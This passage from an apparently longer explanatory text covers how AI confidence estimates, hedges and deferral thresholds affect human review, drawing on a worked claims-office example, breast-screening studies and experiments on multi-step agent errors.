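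p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 75% means a penalty of three points, and a target of 90% means nine.

With these rules, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions. All four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, so a model that refused every question would have beaten them. The researchers also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who relied on leaderboard scores would have rejected it. When the question included the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score.

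The arithmetic is sound, and the experiment shows how an accuracy score could lead a developer to reject something useful. But the experiment doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. The same paper argues that learning to predict text already produces errors about facts that appear only once in the training data, and developers may also favour confident answers because users like them. Sadi and colleagues found that models guessed on two thirds of the incomplete questions, which fits the argument about benchmarks, but they didn't design their study to test why the models guessed.

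### The deferral rule

A test designer can pick any penalty, but an office should work out its threshold from what mistakes and reviews cost. Let L be the cost of a wrong result, c the cost of a review and h the share of reviewed cases that the person gets wrong. If the software's answer stands, the expected cost is (1 − p)L, where p is again the chance that the software is right. If a person takes over, the cost is c + hL, because the review costs money and the person sometimes makes a mistake too. Deferral is cheaper when

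(1 − p)L > c + hL,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − h − c/L.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the claims office €500, a review costs €10 and clerks get 4% of cases wrong. The confidence threshold for skipping review is then 1 − 0.04 − 10/500 = 0.94. At 90% confidence, letting the answer stand costs €50 on average and a review costs €30, including the average cost of clerks' errors, so the case should go to a clerk. At 97%, letting the answer stand costs only €15, so it can stand.

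The threshold drops to 0.76 if a mistake costs €50 and rises to almost 0.96 if it costs €50,000. It never goes above 0.96, because beyond that point the clerk is more likely to be wrong than the software. An office that sends every case where a mistake would be expensive to a person, regardless of the software's confidence, may therefore get worse decisions on some of them, unless the person also sees the software's answer and can combine it with her judgment.

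The rule assumes that confidence is calibrated. If the software reports 97% for a kind of document that it reads correctly only 85% of the time, it keeps those documents at an expected cost of €75 each, when a review would cost €30. This is how a confident error on an unfamiliar case gets past the threshold. The rule also assumes that h is the same for every case, but the smudged receipts that confuse software may confuse clerks as well. If clerks get 12% of them wrong, the threshold for those receipts should be 0.86. (A tired clerk will also have a higher error rate than a fresh one.)

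### Error against the share of cases answered

Moving the threshold changes both coverage, the share of cases the software answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A developer can plot one against the other by sorting past cases by confidence and calculating the error rate for the most confident half, the most confident 70%, and so on. For the 1,000 documents in the claims office, the results might look like this:

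| Share answered by software | Documents passed to clerks | Mistakes left in software's answers | Error rate of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 100 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 300 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

Sending clerks the 100 documents the software is least certain about removes 16 of its mistakes, one more than sending them all the handwritten documents. Clerks who get 4% wrong would add about four mistakes, for a net reduction of about 12. Sending the next 200 documents removes only two more of the software's mistakes, while the clerks add about eight, so the office should stop at roughly 100. The software's last two mistakes are among its most confident answers, so no practical threshold would catch them. If the confidence estimates were useless, the error rate on the documents the software kept would stay at about 2% however many the clerks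 took.

Hedges are a poor basis for such a curve. Based on the figures Sadi and colleagues report, discarding every hedged answer would remove about 17% of the answers but lower the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

### Learning to defer

A single threshold also does not reflect what the clerk is good at. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training a model to take the person's strengths into account, an approach known as learning to defer. The training data include the person's decisions along with the inputs and correct answers. The model can then learn which kinds of case the person tends to get right, and send her those where she is likely to improve the result.

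Suppose the clerk misreads 15% of foreign-language receipts but only 1% of torn ones. With the costs above, the confidence threshold is 83% for foreign-language receipts and 97% for torn ones. The software should then keep a foreign-language receipt at 88% confidence and pass a torn one to the clerk at 95%, even though it is more confident about the torn one.

Training such a system takes many human decisions, including some on easy cases that would normally never reach a person. The basic method also assumes that the human decision-maker stays the same. If a trainee replaces an experienced clerk, the software will keep sending the trainee work suited to the clerk until someone collects new data.

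### Breast screening in Germany: the PRAIM study

German breast screening has tested a form of deferral on a very large scale. Two radiologists normally read each woman's scans independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for more tests. Screening finds cancer in about six women per thousand, so software that called every scan normal would agree with the outcome more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer.

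Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software from the company Vara at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software scores each examination for suspicion and applies two thresholds. Examinations with very low scores, about 60%, get a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. Those with very high scores, roughly 1.5%, activate what the study calls a safety net. The rest are uncertain, and the radiologist reads them without any mark from the software.

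The safety net shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged a scan unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area, and the radiologist decides whether to change the verdict. This order makes the software less likely to sway the first reading. Radiologists still read the scans tagged normal, so the software never closed a case by itself.

The study compared women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using the software with women whose scans were read by two radiologists working without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without. The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 women, radiologists changed their verdict for 1,077 of them, and 204 turned out to have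 cancer.

Radiologists using the software also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations it had tagged normal. They caught these confident errors because they were still reading the scans. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had scored as normal, a higher rate. The "normal" tag may have made some radiologists look less closely, although the counts are small and the two groups differed in other ways.

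Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal examinations. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. This seems better for the programme as a whole, but the 20 women would have received a normal result, and nobody would have noticed the error until a later screening or a symptom.

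PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, often after seeing its tag. Some read the normal scans with it and then switched to their usual program, which had better tools for difficult cases, so the software was used on more of the easy scans. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, so much of the reported advantage depends on the correction for this imbalance. The researchers had to change their analysis plan, though several checks of the new method gave similar results. Vara employees co-wrote the paper.

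More than half of the extra cancers were at a very early stage, confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, but the study could not yet show how many.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their cases by randomly assigning women to two groups. It enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. A low score therefore reduced human checking but did not remove it.

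Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Screening with AI could find more cancers overall and still clear some women who have cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues address this in the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

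| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it did. This makes MASAI stronger evidence than PRAIM that software can direct radiologists' attention safely, at least when a person still reads every scan. MASAI did not test the fully automatic clearance that PRAIM simulated. Sánchez also notes that it did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

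Confident errors remain common among interval cancers, which matter most here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software version used in MASAI on past scans from Norway. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the figure for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening. Under MASAI's rules, though, more than half of the interval cancer scans would have gone to a single radiologist.

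Thresholds also need checking when software moves to a new setting. Google ran its mammography system alongside normal care at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it influence decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibration. A much larger trial now starting in England will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

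## How people respond when a tool says it is unsure

Suppose the claims office gives a clerk the 100 documents that the software is least certain about, each with the date the software read and a note that it may be wrong. The clerk has to notice the note, which is hard if it looks like every other notice on her screen. She also has to understand it as the developer meant it, which she won't if "fairly confident" means 60% to the developer and 95% to her. The note has to identify the date as the doubtful entry, so that she doesn't check the amount beside it instead. Finally, she needs a way to check the date, such as the original photo or a phone call to the customer. If coffee covers the date and she has nothing else to consult, she can only guess, even if the warning is perfect.

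### What readers infer from ordinary answers

Language models usually answer in fluent prose, with no figure for confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge from that prose whether an answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.50. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

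Readers also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the answers.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. Readers became better at estimating whether the model was right, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. They rarely knew the right answer themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

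These models are old, but newer ones may not signal uncertainty much better. Sadi and colleagues measured the hedges in five more recent models and found an AUROC of 0.56.

Small changes in wording can also affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task, using answers that began with different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though the two phrases mean the same thing by most dictionary definitions. All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

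### "I'm not sure, but..."

In the best-known test of hedging, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up. For one group, half of the AI's answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

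| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be chance.

The hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so they couldn't help people tell the two apart. People still did better with them because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution helped. People in the first-person group were nearly as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole tool.

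The same hedges could do harm in a more accurate tool. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted this way, hedges placed at random would help only when the tool was right less than about 74% of the time. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, like the claims software, they would lower people's accuracy by nearly three percentage points. These estimates are uncertain, but they show why an accurate tool needs hedges that appear mainly on its wrong answers.

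Most participants who saw hedges thought, as intended, that the system had trouble with the question. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which may be a drawback where people already trust a tool too little. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* offers first-person hedges as a design pattern based on this study. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

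### Marking the whole answer, each step or each word

A hedge at the start of a long answer does not tell the reader which part to check. More detailed marking should help, and Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people, none of whom had a medical job, eight hard medical questions with answers that a small version of GPT-4o had written in advance. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could click on links in the answer or search the web before choosing yes or no.

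The researchers divided people into four equal groups. One saw no confidence information, and another saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw the answer as a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

| Confidence shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
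|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. Perhaps the large amount of unshaded text reassured people. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

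Showing a confidence score for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced outside checking. People clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without confidence information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. The drop in searching may be less of a concern, because people who saw the scores searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and most of the searches they skipped seem to have been on questions the AI got right.

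Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. One person who felt very confident and reported checking carefully on the web got only half of the questions right. For people without medical training, more checking was not enough to answer these questions correctly.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays looked very different and each used a different way of estimating confidence. The single score was the model's own stated figure. The step scores were also stated figures, which the researchers then adjusted, while the shading was based on the probability of each word. Villavicencio and colleagues defend using different methods by arguing that real products need them for different levels of detail. The study is therefore useful to someone choosing between three such displays, but it doesn't establish that finer marking generally leads to more agreement.

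### Perfect and real warning signals

All these displays depend on how well the estimate picks out mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) separated the effect of a hedge from the quality of the signal behind it. The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI picks one from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the AI picked. The 210 participants took that person's place, read the conversation up to one of the AI's moves and decided whether to accept it.

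The AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants who saw its original messages, which often just repeated the instruction, accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, for some groups, a hedge. In one version, they used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they added a hedge wherever the AI's own estimate showed high uncertainty.

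| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description and perfectly placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description and hedges from the AI's own estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

Acceptance of the wrong moves that received a perfect hedge fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. People given perfect hedges told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

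No real product has the answer key, and hedges based on the AI's own estimate worked much less well. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. Acceptance of the 13 right moves that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. These breakdowns involve few moves, and the overall differences between this group and the group with descriptions alone were not statistically significant. The study gives no evidence that hedges based on the AI's estimate helped. Participants were judging recordings, so they had no chance to learn how reliable the hedges were.

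Better signals exist, but they are far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% by withholding uncertain answers would mean discarding more than half of its right ones. In the claims office, a perfect signal would mark 20 documents. The real one marks 100 and catches 16 of the mistakes, eight times as many as marking 100 at random would catch. But the other 84 marked documents are fine, so a clerk who distrusts every marked reading will usually be wrong. The marks help her only if she can look at the document and decide for herself.

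The precise description in the puzzle study worked the same way. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without any estimate of confidence, because people could compare the piece with their own instruction. The claims office could similarly show an enlarged image of the date next to the software's reading.

### Clarifying questions and everyday conversations

When a request is unclear, a tool can ask a question instead of hedging. This often improves the answer, but it may also make people check the answer less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging the installation of a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person then saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the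 assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock or hire someone, follow that preference, and still miss the installation deadline.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the good ones (76% against 61%), so the questions raised acceptance in general. When the mistake concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, they accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

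Participants who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their ratings of trust did not differ significantly. A company that tracked only satisfaction and trust would not notice that users saw less need to double-check. The assistant in this study always asked questions, so people might react differently to a tool that asks only when it is uncertain.

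Everyday use suggests that hedges have only a small effect on what people say next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. The ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who simply carried on was about 10% higher after hedged answers than after other answers. The corresponding ratio for users who disputed the answer was about 4% higher. These are correlations, and the records do not show whether anyone checked the answers elsewhere.

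Even users who wanted to check a claim often had no source to open. In the exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim, 31.9% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true share with links was probably higher, because the collections did not preserve all of them.

### Making people answer first

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. With AI, a person may have to commit to an answer first or explain why the AI's suggestion could be wrong. In Germany's PRAIM study, for example, radiologists committed to an answer before seeing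 a safety net alert.

An answer that a person gives before seeing the software's is useful because the software has not influenced it. If a clerk reads a smudged date as 8 March and the software then shows 3 March, the disagreement is evidence of a mistake. If she had seen the software's answer first, she might have read the date as 3 March too.

According to research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026), designs that force people to think harder reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) suggests this is because people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes. Forcing designs remove some of that choice, but they can't make people think well.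 In a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, and they did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Forcing also slows people down and can annoy them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes earlier work in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. At one minute per document, a clerk who had to read every date before seeing the software's answer would need almost 17 hours a day, so having software read the dates would save the office little. If the clerk did this only for the 100 uncertain documents, it would take an hour and 40 minutes, but the clerk would miss the four mistakes among the other 900.

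*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) predicts that when a tool withholds its advice entirely, people who consider themselves expert will need less mental effort, because they have no advice to reconcile with their own view. Novices may not benefit in this way, since they still have to make the decision and must also work out why the tool gave no advice.

### Do uncertainty displays preserve people's judgment?

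These experiments concern single decisions, but some philosophers worry more about what happens to people who use such tools for years. In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that when AI does much of the work and gives few clues about when it is failing, people may lose the ability to spot errors, allow for uncertainty and monitor their own thinking. They see this as a loss of autonomy because people need that ability to pursue their own goals.

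R. Sass, replying to an earlier paper of theirs, recommended uncertainty estimates, explanations, and professional training in how to use both. A person who knows which outputs are doubtful can examine those closely and trust the rest. Without such a signal, she would have to scrutinise everything or guess where to look.

Buijsman and colleagues agree that this would help but say it is not enough. Even if the warnings were well calibrated and rare, a person with little to do except wait for them might stop paying attention, as drivers do when a car mostly drives itself. An employer might also reward quick decisions and penalise staff who stop to think. They argue that the proposal puts too much of the burden on users and too little on the people who design the work. They concede that it is an open question whether good training and enough time would overcome the problem.

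The experiments on hedges and confidence displays can't settle this dispute, because they lasted about 20 minutes and did not measure whether skills declined. They do support a narrower version of the objection, that a warning is of limited use to someone who lacks the knowledge or evidence to act on it. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study learned when to doubt the model but could not improve on its answers.

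Buijsman and colleagues instead suggest giving people only the cases the tool is unsure about, so that they have enough real work to stay alert. In the claims office, the clerk would work through the 100 uncertain documents properly rather than glancing at all 1,000. But she would not see the other 900, so she could not catch the software's mistakes in them.

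## How errors and doubts pass through a chain of steps

Each of the eight steps in the invented claims office is right 98% of the time. If errors are random and any one of them spoils a claim, 85.1% of claims (0.98⁸) come out right. Of the day's 1,000 claims, that is 851 correct and 149 with at least one mistake.

This calculation assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The eight steps each make 20 mistakes a day, 160 in all. If every mistake falls on a different claim, 160 claims are wrong and the office gets 84% right. If all eight steps fail on the same 20 claims, perhaps because the documents are barely legible, it gets 98% right. Each step's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the office can't tell from those figures which case it is in.

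Errors at different steps are usually related. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies software that works out value-added tax, notes that one wrong classification can distort later decisions about the country, the rate and any exemption. Multiplying the accuracy rates of the steps underestimates how many cases come out fully right when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and overestimates it when handoffs between steps add errors of their own.

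Multiplying the steps' accuracy rates gives the exact overall rate if the office measures each step only on claims that every earlier step got right. But that requires checking claims from start to finish, and the office can then just count how many are right. If it checked 400 finished claims and found 340 right, it would know the true rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, without assuming anything about how errors are related.

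### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated whole

Multiplying the confidence figures for each step can give the wrong figure for the whole job, even when each one is well calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step example. Suppose the outcome depends on a fair coin, and both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. The correct confidence for each step is 50%. Multiplying gives 25%, but the whole job succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. Each step still succeeds half the time and multiplying still gives 25%, but the job never succeeds.

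For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With two steps at 98%, this is 0.9604 + 0.0196ρ, so the correlation can change the result by only about two percentage points. Over a longer chain it can matter much more.

Lin and colleagues also give a limit on the error from multiplying the steps' success rates together. Let p be a step's success rate over all cases, and q its success rate on cases where every earlier step was right. The chain's true success rate differs from the product of the p values by no more than the sum of the gaps between p and q for every step after the first. If each later step in the claims office were 98% accurate overall but 99% accurate on claims with no earlier mistake, the seven one-point gaps would give a limit of seven points. The true rate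 would be 91.3%, which is 6.3 points above the 85.1% found by multiplication.

They tested this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out tasks through text commands. The simulator can calculate the shortest remaining route to the goal, so they counted a step as wrong if it made that route longer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. Multiplying the step accuracies predicted that 49.0% of episodes would reach step 20 without a wrong step, but 62.2% did. That 13.2-point gap was within the limit of 23.3 points. But by step 50 the limit had grown to 75.7 points, which is too large to be useful.

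Multiplication was too pessimistic there because errors clustered, but poor calibration can make it far too optimistic. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at single steps contributed about ten times as much to the discrepancy as the correlation did. If the stated confidence at every step in the claims office were 99% instead of 98%, the product would be 92.3%, and the office would expect only 77 bad claims.

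### Confidence over long runs

An agent can also estimate at each step whether the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the step number. The table gives AUROC scores, where guessing would score 0.50. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one document.

| Task and model | Agent's stated chance of success | Step number alone |
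|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number predicts success well in ALFWorld because successful episodes end early, while failing ones tend to continue until the step limit. An agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. But over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of success by an average of 42 percentage points, and Llama by 83. Llama's estimates were misleading even as a relative measure, because it tended to be more confident in episodes that failed.

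On HotpotQA, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave confidence estimates that distinguished good runs from bad better than the step number did, though the step number carried almost no information there. The model was still overconfident at every step. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the experiments don't show how well the best current models judge their own progress over 50 steps.

The ALFWorld results also show that an agent's stated confidence can give little warning of an error. In episodes that contained an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models' stated confidence was about 85%. They recovered in roughly six in ten of these episodes but completed the task in at most one in ten. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps the agents used up while recovering.

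Other methods of estimating confidence have done only somewhat better. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three on simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as the agents. The methods predicted whether a run would succeed with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69.

Uncertainty measures can help identify a failing run without showing which step to correct. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,864 agent runs about 82,000 times in total, varying the step after which they inserted a correction or the method they used. On tasks in simulated apps, a combination of 14 uncertainty measures identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within a failed run, each individual measure's ranking of the steps was almost unrelated to where a correction helped. Corrections at random steps also caused some runs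 to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Software made these corrections, and where a person should check is a separate question.

### When a handoff drops the doubt

Suppose a receipt in the claims office is dated 03/05, and the first step assigns a 95% chance to 3 May and a 5% chance to 5 March. Because 95% is above the office's 94% threshold, the claim goes ahead with 3 May. The fourth step looks for a storm on 3 May, correctly finds none, and reports with high confidence that the weather records don't support the claim. If the storm was on 5 March, the office will refuse a valid claim, and the reviewer will see only the fourth step's high-confidence finding.

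*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents generally. When a handoff keeps a result but leaves out its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as an established fact. Passing on "3 May, 95%" would help a little, but the fourth step would still have no alternative date to try.

If the later step received both dates, it could use the weather records to choose between them. Suppose the records show a storm on the true date for 90% of genuine storm claims, and on any other date only 2% of the time. If they show a storm on 5 March and none on 3 May, the chance that 5 March is the right date rises from 5% to about 96%. Passing on the first step's small doubt would therefore let the later step correct the mistake.

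A written account of every alternative would grow longer at each handoff and take more computation to process. Shi and colleagues instead pass on a short list of possible answers, with how strongly each is supported and some of the model's internal numerical state. A trained component then updates the support as new evidence arrives. They compared this method with four others on four sets of questions, using two small models. It gave the best answers and the best error detection in all eight combinations of model and question set. On one set of yes-or-no questions, its answers scored 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for the next-best method.

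These were controlled exercises in which one part of a system formed an opinion and another received it along with new evidence, so they don't show how the method would work in a real office. The list of possible answers is also fixed at the start, so if 5 March isn't on it, later evidence can at best shift support to a general "other" category. A reviewer can't read a model's internal state, so the office would still need to show her the two dates in words.

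Passing work from one step to the next can lose evidence as well as doubts. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) warns that when software summarises its work for the next step, it tends to drop related items together. A summary that leaves out the second date may therefore also leave out the customer's email that mentions March.

Because of these losses, splitting a job is not always worthwhile. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares them with the errors a model makes when it has to handle too much material at once. Splitting helps on long jobs that divide cleanly, but on short ones even a small loss at each handoff makes the result worse. Splitting also does little for a model that can't do the individual steps. On one task, dividing the work according to an expert's plan raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6.

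### When a needed step is missing

A chain can also fail when every step is right. Suppose a customer claims for food that spoiled in a power cut, and the power company has already compensated them for it. The fifth of the claims office's eight steps searches for earlier claims on the same loss and correctly finds none, because the customer never made one to this insurer. The other seven steps are right too, but none of the eight checks whether somebody else has already paid, so the customer receives compensation twice.

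If ten customers a day are in this position, the office makes ten wrong payments a day, however accurate its steps become. Tests and confidence figures for the separate steps won't reveal the problem, because each step does its own task correctly. To find it, somebody has to compare what the office paid on finished claims with what it should have paid.

People can at least check a fixed list of eight steps for gaps. When an agent plans its own steps, the list may differ for every claim, and the agent may leave out a step it included the day before.

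### Voting on very small steps

Some researchers argue that the remedy for accumulating errors is to split work into much smaller steps. A very small step has a clear answer, so software can attempt it several times and compare the results. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in every 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 mistakes.

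The MAKER system makes a separate request to a language model for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model has to return only the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other. It also discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to be wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and k set to 3, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error.

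The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a lead of two. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with. After two votes, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise the votes are split and the contest is back where it started. The right answer therefore wins with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For a lead of k, the formula is

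pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

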